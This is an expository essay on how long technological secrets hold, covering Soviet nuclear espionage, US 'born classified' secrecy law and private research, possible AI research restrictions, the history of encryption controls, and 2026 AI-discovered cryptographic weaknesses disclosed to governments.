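### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was possible. Before 1945, a government had to decide how much to spend without knowing whether any affordable sum would be enough. He compares this to an auction in which everyone pays their bid but only the winner gets anything. If half the necessary money buys no bomb, a cautious government may prefer to spend nothing. Once another country has built a bomb, most of the risk of spending the money for nothing is gone.

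The United States revealed this secret by bombing Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Stalin already knew a lot about the American project. Soviet agents had reported that a plutonium bomb would be tested in July, and Holloway thinks Stalin probably heard this just before he met Truman at Potsdam. But his own programme was still small. Kurchatov had pleaded with Beria for more support in a September 1944 letter published by the Wilson Center, and in May 1945 the two men asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

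Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them finding or mining uranium.

Stalin had received the MAUD findings almost four years earlier, but it took the bombing of Hiroshima to make him spend on this scale. He also had other reasons. The war was ending, which freed workers and materials, and he expected the Americans to use their monopoly to put pressure on him.

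On 12 August the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, written by the same Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to go home after the war and talk. A published account would show them what they were allowed to say, and he could threaten to prosecute anyone who said more. The report covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped most countries. The Soviets already knew much of it and mainly used it to check what their spies had told them.

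They did learn something from a sentence that officials deleted. Some of the substances that build up in a running reactor absorb neutrons and can shut it down, a problem called poisoning. The first edition included a sentence explaining that poisoning had very nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State. Officials removed it before Princeton University Press published the book in September. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the deleted sentence, word for word, in the Russian translation, which otherwise seemed to follow the Princeton edition.

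Someone in the Soviet Union had evidently compared the two texts. Ord concludes that the deletion alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. This is likely, but the translation alone does not prove that the deletion changed how they built their reactors.

### The test that surprised the CIA

American officials did not know how much had leaked, and they expected their monopoly to last well into the 1950s. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), analysts predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their bomb. According to Burr, the analysts gave mid-1953 again on 20 September.

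Their biggest mistake was about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had little usable ore, and they thought Allied control of ore and mining equipment was working. Better evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In early 1947 a source there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal, and nobody needed so much of it for anything else.

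The analysts calculated that this was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They even inferred that the Soviets were building two large reactors. But by their estimate, the Soviets had too little ore for such a project. They trusted that estimate and concluded that the project was going badly.

They also based their timetable on the American project, even though the Soviets had captured German specialists and knew that a bomb would work. As late as 1950 the CIA believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets. But espionage cannot explain the whole error. If it saved the Soviets two years, a forecast two years earlier than mid-1953 would still have been almost two years too late. British intelligence also put too much weight on the shortage of uranium, but its forecast of January 1951 was much closer.

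The CIA had given the question little attention. Steury counts about 80 estimates by its analysts between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme.

The Air Force was better prepared, because it had begun to set up a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests in 1947. On 3 September 1949 one of its weather planes flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust. The filters set off the system's 112th alert. The previous 111 all had natural causes. More flights collected samples, the Navy found traces in rainwater, and British planes detected the radioactive cloud north of Scotland. Laboratories analysed the debris and showed that it came from a recent plutonium explosion.

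On 9 September 1949 the head of the CIA told Truman about "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a report highlighted by *Foreign Policy* magazine. Two weeks later Truman announced the Soviet test to the public in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (Truman 1949). The Soviets had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their programme, and Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin. Stalin later learned from spies in the British Embassy how the Americans had detected the test.

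### What the four-year gap measures

Shulman and Armstrong used the dates of the first nuclear tests as evidence that a country can keep a long lead. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the American one, but the most important secrets mostly leaked in much less time. The dates below come from Ord, Holloway and Steury.

| Secret | Allies knew | Moscow knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
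| The MAUD findings that a bomb was practical | July 1941 | October 1941 | 3 months |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | December 1942 | March 1943 | 3 months |
| Reactors make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
| The detailed design of the implosion bomb | July 1945 | October 1945 | 3 months |

The first date for the reactor is when the Americans got one running, and the first date for implosion is when they tested the bomb, though they had thought of both earlier. Ord estimates that key ideas generally leaked two months to two years after the breakthrough. Plutonium fits this range only if the count starts in early 1941, when American chemists first isolated it.

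By the end of 1945, the Soviets had the design and knew it worked, but they lacked plutonium. The Americans took 34 months from their full commitment in September 1942 to their first test. If the Soviets had worked at the same pace from August 1945, they would have tested a bomb in about June 1948. Most of the gap between the first American and Soviet tests is the time it takes to build reactors and chemical plants and make enough plutonium.

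Uranium could explain much of the remaining delay of about 14 months. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get it. Khariton and a colleague had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov said this find saved a year on their first experimental reactor. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons from territory that was about to become part of the Soviet zone. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and eventually they got as much as they needed. Groves had assumed that uranium was rare, but low-grade ore is common, and Stalin was willing to use an enormous amount of labour to extract it.

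Holloway also mentions problems unrelated to ore. The Soviets had to close their first production reactor for a year, and much of the country was in ruins. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, so the test that shocked the Americans was two years behind his schedule. No one can say exactly how much of the delay came from Allied control of uranium, but a year is a plausible upper limit.

The four years are therefore a poor guide to how long secrecy could protect a technology that needs no rare ore or new factories. If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, even perfect secrecy about the design would have delayed their first test only until 1950 or 1951.

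## Private nuclear research under American secrecy law since 1946

In 1946, Congress passed a law that could make a private person's ideas about nuclear weapons a state secret. Some writers now see it as a model for controlling AI research. It has been in force long enough to judge how well it works on people who never worked for the government.

### Secret from birth

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was less restrictive than the final law. It would have let scientists publish basic research and restricted only "related technical information". Congress found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada made members more cautious. The Secretary of War also warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information that private persons had discovered themselves.

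*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, recounts that the final Act created a category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. A new Act in 1954 let companies see some of this information but kept almost the same definition of Restricted Data.

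Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists and stays secret until an official releases it, whereas with most secrets an official must first decide that the information needs protection. Critics and officials came to call this rule "born classified". Richard Hewlett, the government historian whose study the committee printed, wrote that it applied even to information generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

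Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that anyone may have such an idea but may not share it with people the government has not cleared. Under the 1954 Act, disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country could bring ten years in prison. Disclosing it with intent to do either could bring a life sentence.

The 1954 Act also helped the government learn about private work. Anyone who invented something useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy had to report it or apply for a patent. The Patent Office showed these applications to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project. The Commission could then ask for a secrecy order. In 1980 its successor, the Department of Energy, maintained secrecy orders on 76 privately owned applications. Such orders lasted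 11 years on average.

Congress never made clear whether it meant the law to cover private work. In 1947 the Attorney General thought it probably did, but he suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt. Congress did not add them. The question seldom came up at first, because nearly everyone in the field worked for the government or had signed a contract that included its secrecy rules. In 1950 *Scientific American* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the Commission asked it to cut several sentences. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

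### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Many machines in a row can enrich uranium enough for a bomb. They use little electricity, and a centrifuge plant, unlike Oak Ridge, could be small enough to hide.

American officials worried about centrifuges well before anyone had a working plant. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* reports that in 1954 they opposed Brazil's attempt to buy some from West Germany. In December 1959 Marshall, the Commission's director of classification, argued in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that the design had to be kept secret because it could help an "unfriendly nation" make weapons.

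Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research on gas centrifuges, so American secrecy alone would have achieved little. In 1960 the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, knew this might not work but thought it "worth trying", according to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*.

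Several American companies wanted to start their own centrifuge research that year. The Commission could make a company accept the secrecy rules in return for access to government data, but a company that relied on its own ideas had no such reason to agree. In April 1961 the Commission therefore extended its rules to all private centrifuge work, whether or not the company wanted government data. Later in the 1960s, when the government's contractors were well ahead, the Commission asked four companies to stop their research, and all four did.

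The Commission had much more trouble writing a general rule for private nuclear information. Its staff drafted one in 1964, but Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act covered private data at all. He would have expected Congress to say so before taking such a drastic step. The department eventually accepted a version without criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee called the wording of the Act "fragile support" for the rule and thought the rule violated the First Amendment. After several more drafts, the Commission dropped the matter in 1969.

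Centrifuge secrecy worked well on American companies but failed abroad. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole the technology in Europe, and it later spread to Iran and North Korea. The four governments had kept it secret for about 15 years before the theft. That figure probably overstates what secrecy achieved, because few countries were trying to build centrifuges then and the machines are difficult to make.

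### Laser fusion and laser enrichment

In late 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the Commission about its work on nuclear fusion. Fusion joins light nuclei and supplies much of the energy of a hydrogen bomb. KMS wanted to produce controlled fusion by heating small fuel pellets with powerful laser pulses. The same research could help weapon designers, so the information this private company was producing was secret from birth.

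The Commission had just abandoned the rule that would have covered this case, so it had to negotiate with the company rather than issue an order as governments normally do. It returned to a method from the 1950s, an unpaid contract that bound the company to the secrecy rules. The Commission's lawyers had earlier called it "very unorthodox" to require private people to sign such contracts.

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the company's fusion business, KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. The government put a secrecy order on the application that October and lifted it four years later. By then *Scientific American* had run an article on laser fusion. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in a weapon. The Department of Energy took Brueckner's side, and a court overruled the refusal in June 1980. Secrecy had not kept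 KMS out of the field, but Brueckner had waited almost ten years for a ruling that he could patent his invention.

The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a process that uses lasers to separate isotopes such as uranium-235 and uranium-238. On 26 June 2001 the American Secretary of Energy ruled that some of the privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. Quist describes this as the first decision under a 1998 regulation. That regulation requires the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department classifies private information, so in practice such information is no longer quite secret from the moment it is created.

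It is hard to say how well the SILEX restriction has worked. No country is known to have copied the process, but one that had done so for a weapons programme would have strong reasons to hide it.

### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government never claimed that he had seen secret documents. The Department of Energy received a copy to check for accuracy and replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data. It said the magazine could publish if it cut or rewrote those parts, but the editors refused.

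On 9 March the government obtained a temporary court order against publication, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction. American courts presume that orders stopping publication in advance, called *prior restraints*, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

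Warren thought the hydrogen bomb met that test. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". The article contained technical information, whereas the Pentagon Papers were mostly history. This time the government could also point to an Act of Congress that allowed courts to stop the disclosure of such information. Morland said he had used public sources. Warren answered that some of the concepts had never appeared in public, and that it took skill to pick out the relevant facts and put them together.

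While the magazine appealed, a Californian computer programmer named Charles Hansen wrote an 18-page letter containing much the same information as the article. He sent it to several newspapers and three members of Congress. On 15 September the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* printed it, and on 17 September the government dropped its case, having held back the article for six months. No higher court ruled on Warren's decision, and a year later the government conceded that it would not prosecute anyone.

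To win the injunction, the government filed a public statement by Secretary of Defense Harold Brown that Morland's article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of the weapon. Until then, a foreign reader could not have been sure that Morland was right. Officials had made a similar mistake with the Smyth Report, when they drew Soviet attention to a sentence by deleting it.

During the same period, a Harvard student, Dmitri Rotow, visited the library at Los Alamos and found a weapons report that someone had declassified by mistake.

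The Department of Energy told Congress that the Act had worked because two courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the Act had not suppressed the information, which seems a better test of whether it worked. He asked whether the department relied mainly on the threat of using the law. The department's lawyer answered that this "may very well be true", according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

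### Could a similar law cover AI research?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider whether Congress could apply the same approach to AI. Agencies would be able to classify sensitive AI research, including work by universities and companies, and people who published it anyway would face penalties. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from malicious groups and rival states.

The greatest legal obstacle is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher conclude that such a scheme would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show the same direct, immediate and irreparable threat as in 1979. That would be difficult for a paper on, say, a cheaper way to train a model, because harm would follow only if somebody read the paper, paid for the computers, trained a dangerous model and then misused it or lost control of it. Warren did accept a similarly long chain of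 events, since a country also needs a large industry to build a hydrogen bomb. But everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while a judge in an AI case might have to rely on predictions about a system that nobody has built.

The government would probably find it easier to license finished models than to classify ideas. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, because researchers write them in code that other people read and discuss. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because weights instruct a machine rather than express an idea to anyone. The courts have not settled this, though they heard related disputes over encryption code in the 1990s. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building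 free-speech protections into any licensing system.

There is also no AI version of the Atomic Energy Act. Presidents created the ordinary classification system by executive order, and under President Carter's 1978 order, officials could classify private research only if it revealed official secrets or the government had first acquired a proprietary interest in it. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court expects agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The law would need to be precise. The Atomic Energy Commission's statute used the words "all data", yet its lawyers tried for five years to turn it into a rule for private research and failed.

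Even a well-written law on AI secrecy would apply to a field very different from nuclear research in 1946. The government then already held most of the important nuclear secrets, and most of the Americans who understood them had worked on its project. Universities teach many of the main AI techniques, and a large industry depends on them.

Nuclear secrecy became hard to maintain once companies wanted to build power stations. In 1953 the Commission's director of classification told Congress that it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other countries had published. Four years later a patent lawyer, Theodore Kenyon, complained that outsiders were afraid to publish anything "except what they know to be stale". He said the Commission had at first released data by the spoonful and was now releasing it by the shovelful. A law on AI research would face at least as much commercial pressure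 from the start, and the scarcity of uranium would not help to enforce it.

One reply is that the government does not need a new law, because its existing national security powers are broad. It can put secrecy orders on patent applications, restrict exports and require secrecy in its contracts, and emergency powers may let it do more in a crisis. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models.

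The nuclear cases support this reply. *Scientific American* and the four centrifuge companies complied with the Commission's requests without a court order, and Quist knows of only one lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused. A large AI company that wants government contracts and permission to sell abroad has more to lose from a legal fight than a small magazine did.

But this kind of pressure works only on people whom the government can identify and who need something from it. It failed with Hansen, who had no company to protect, and the government could not apply it to Khan. If American officials became convinced that human-level AI was close, they could probably make the leading American companies stop publishing within months. They would have much less influence over university researchers and foreign laboratories, and they could not take back methods that were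 already public.

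## Encryption: from state monopoly to public software

Until the 1970s, governments employed most of the world's expert cryptographers and kept their work secret. By 2000, anyone with a computer could download strong encryption for free. The American attempt to restrict encryption failed, as Hanson reportedly said, but officials noticed the technology early. British government cryptographers invented much of it before anyone outside government did, and the NSA saw the danger before the most important public paper was published.

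Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Traditionally the sender and the recipient used the same key, so they had to meet or send a courier to share it before they could exchange encrypted messages. An army with thousands of radios had to print, deliver and guard huge numbers of keys.

Public-key encryption removes the need for a courier to deliver secret keys. The recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

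The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message. To decrypt it, the recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The private exponent 7 works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore find the 7 too. Real keys use primes of about 300 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split the product of two such primes with today's computers.

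### Two discoveries

James Ellis worked on protecting military communications at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s he believed, like everyone else, that two people could not communicate secretly unless they already shared a secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled that a 1944 Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient could remove it because he knew what he had added. He needed no key because he took part in the scrambling.

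One night in bed Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could. His proof, written up in January 1970, used three imaginary look-up tables. The recipient chooses a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient looks up that entry together with his secret number in the third table and finds the message. An eavesdropper can have copies of all three tables, but if they are large and random enough, she cannot work backwards to the secret number. Nobody could build tables that big, and Ellis thought his number theory was too weak to find a practical substitute.

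His colleague Clifford Cocks found one, essentially RSA, in November 1973. A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson came up with a different scheme, and after that a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key in public. Each picks a secret number, raises a public number to that power, divides by another public number and sends the remainder. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, divides by the same public number and takes the remainder. Both end up with the same number because the order of the powers makes no difference. Williamson did not write this up until August 1976.

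Researchers outside government had nearly caught up. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had found a slower way for strangers to agree on a key. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented the idea of public-key encryption at a computer conference, but they had no working method. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, reports that Ellis told his colleagues in a secret paper that July that the two had little idea how to find one. A month later Diffie and Hellman worked out the same key exchange as Williamson, and they published it in November. Their paper also proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman wrote up RSA at MIT in April 1977.

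GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. By then its documents had been secret for over twenty years, but Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe GCHQ's claim.

### The attack that IBM kept quiet

Secret agencies kept a much longer lead in breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted for unclassified data in 1977. By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered an attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

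The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen, and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. A perfect cipher would produce every possible difference about equally often, but a weaker one produces some differences too often in the last stages of the scrambling. The attacker can guess a small piece of the key, use it to undo the final stage and check whether the expected difference appears. Guessing the key piece by piece takes far less work than trying every possible key.

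IBM strengthened the Data Encryption Standard (DES) against an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA, which apparently already knew about the attack, wanted IBM to keep it secret so that foreign designers wouldn't learn to protect their own ciphers, and IBM agreed. Academics spent years searching DES for a trapdoor, partly because nobody would explain its design. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that IBM had designed DES to resist it.

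| Idea | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years |
| Encryption based on prime numbers (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | August 1976, from an earlier idea | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

The lead was also uneven. In 1977 Merkle and Hellman published another kind of public-key encryption. It turned out to be weak, but by Ellis's account nobody in the secret world had thought of it. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, published an attack that needs less data to break DES than differential cryptanalysis does. IBM had not designed DES to resist it, so the NSA either did not know about the attack in the 1970s or chose not to mention it.

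GCHQ got very little from being first. In December 1977, almost eight years after Ellis's proof, it was still only considering possible applications. Computers were slow, but secrecy was a more basic problem, because public-key encryption is most valuable between strangers, who cannot use a method that only one agency knows. According to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019), Ellis admitted to Diffie that outsiders made much more of the idea than GCHQ had.

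Word even leaked out that GCHQ had been first. Diffie had heard something by 1982, when he persuaded a reluctant Ellis to meet him in Cheltenham. Bomgardner recounts that they went to a pub, where Diffie asked Ellis how he had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis would not confirm that he had, replying, "That is what you did. Who said I did?"

A secret attack is different because an agency can use it alone and its targets may never find out. Sixteen years of differential cryptanalysis could have been very valuable to the NSA, but no public record shows which foreign ciphers it broke this way, so outsiders can't tell how valuable it was.

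### Pressure on researchers

The NSA reacted quickly to the public discovery. On 15 October 1976 Andrew Arenth, who worked on communications security there, wrote a memo on the damage. Bomgardner quotes his conclusion that non-secret encryption "is a 'SECRET' no longer". In early 1979 another NSA official, the mathematician Robert Kibler, warned that the new methods might make foreign messages harder to read. He worried even more that the rest of the world was learning ideas the agency had thought only it knew.

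In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of the new papers. He warned that authors might break the arms-export rules if they published on encryption or discussed it at meetings that foreigners attended. Hellman and his students were about to present their work at a conference at Cornell. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman gave the students' talks himself, because the university could more easily defend a professor. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months. The government prosecuted nobody. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own, and the Senate intelligence committee agreed.

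The NSA did use its legal powers in April 1978. At its request, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. The inventors went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The inventors could have avoided the orders by publishing instead of applying for patents, as Diffie and Hellman had done with their first papers.

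The NSA had no law like the one that let nuclear officials claim that private ideas were secret from birth. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, thought there should be some legal limit on publication, but in 1981 a panel of academics that included the NSA's top lawyer recommended voluntary review instead. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publishing them, and the agency could ask for changes, which authors were free to refuse. It seldom asked for any. Davida, who sat on the panel, opposed even voluntary review.

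The NSA also tried to fund encryption research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman it would not pay for the encryption part of his research proposal, because the NSA wanted to. Adleman objected that the NSA might then control what he published, and the Foundation eventually funded the work itself.

The notice lag was 22 months if measured from the conference paper of June 1976 to the secrecy orders, but Arenth's memo came only four months after the paper. These dates suggest that governments can notice an important technology, at least when it falls within the work of an agency that employs many mathematicians. GCHQ's staff had the idea first and understood it well, but they did not foresee that banks and shops would need it more than armies did.

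### Exports, the Clipper chip and free speech

The government had more influence over companies than over professors, because companies wanted to sell abroad. American export controls treated encryption as a munition. From 1992 companies could easily get a licence for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else.

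In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher using idle computers, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the foreign version. By January 1997 a Berkeley student needed three and a half hours to break a 40-bit key. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could make the chip encrypt without sending the data that police needed to identify the key. Few people wanted to buy a telephone with a built-in way to tap it, and the government bought most of those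 sold.

By then a better product, PGP, was available for free. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released it in June 1991 to encrypt email using RSA, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, but even a conviction could not have recalled the copies.

The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's code on paper in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

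Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish a short encryption program called Snuffle. The next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that computer code is a form of speech, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it set officials no firm deadline and gave applicants no prompt way to reach a court. An appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew its decision that autumn so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they could, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended a few years later without a binding precedent.

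The government had been loosening its export controls since 1996. At the end of that year it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to add a way for police to recover keys. In 1998 it dropped this condition. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to break a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The rules of January 2000 let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review. They also let anyone put encryption code on the internet after notifying the government. Later that year, the United States chose a Belgian design to replace DES as its own standard.

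### Why the controls failed, and what they delayed

Encryption didn't depend on a scarce material that governments could control, as nuclear weapons depend on uranium. A competent programmer who had read the RSA paper could write a working program in days. Every later restriction applied to a method that was already in libraries.

Commercial demand raised the economic cost of the controls. Hellman, in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, described business interest in encryption as "almost explosive" as early as 1978, and once people began to shop on the web, nearly every large software company needed encryption. Foreign suppliers sold to the customers whom American companies could not serve. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies could then tell Congress that the rules cost them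 sales without keeping encryption from anyone.

The courts probably mattered less. Patel's rulings threatened the whole licensing system, but the administration had already started to loosen it, and the last decision in Bernstein's favour stood for less than six months.

The NSA tried to restrict public encryption for more than twenty years, and it made concessions because it could not stop people from copying software. A stronger motive, which the LessWrong reply to Hanson predicted states would have with human-level AI, would not have helped.

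Some observers nevertheless think that the NSA did rather well. It could succeed even if some foreigners had encryption, as long as most foreign messages stayed readable. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their telephone or browser, and for two decades after 1976 that encryption was usually weak or absent. Bomgardner, writing for the agency's own history centre, says that despite all the worry, the NSA "continued to successfully prosecute its mission", but he gives no figures.

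Governments also sought access to messages encrypted with commercial products. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and they rigged many of the machines. In 1996 the foreign version of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits in a form that the NSA could read, so the agency had to guess only the other 40. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA later spent about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products, partly to make their encryption easier to break.

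How long the restriction held therefore depends on whom it was meant to stop. A determined foreign group with a good programmer could use strong public-key encryption from 1977, so the restriction held against them for almost no time. Ordinary foreign users of American software had to wait until about 2000. A reasonable estimate is that the controls account for five of those 23 years for browsers and email, because few people had any reason to encrypt before the web became popular in the mid-1990s.

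The delay also weakened security. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, so an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. Americans who had never been subject to the limits were vulnerable too.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

By 2026 private companies were finding weaknesses and reporting them to the agencies. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for digital signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. A quantum computer could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one.

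HAWK's security depends on a mathematical problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Using this symmetry cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours, $100,000 of computing and some guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert.

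Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave the US government and some companies advance copies. It published the attack on 28 July and posted it to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers then withdrew HAWK. The government ran the competition and received the result early, but Anthropic described its contacts with officials as consultation and did not mention needing their permission.

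In November, Google DeepMind announced two results on 1024-bit RSA keys. The first concerns padding, the fixed data that software adds to a message before signing it, to prevent forgery. DeepMind's agents showed that padding stops helping if an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that their attack was 1,600 times better than the best one known and took less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key. The agents also found a way to share the work of factoring many keys of the same size, which reduced the work of breaking each additional key by a factor of about 30. Researchers from the University of California, San Diego and Inria, a French public research institute, took part, so government-funded scientists helped with the discovery, but iXBT mentions no official who reviewed it before publication.

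Neither disclosure was very dangerous. No one had deployed HAWK, and most organisations had retired 1024-bit keys.

Officials became much more involved when AI found weaknesses in encryption still in use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed such weaknesses, and urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Two days earlier Anthropic had published papers on lattices, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. But a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

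In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

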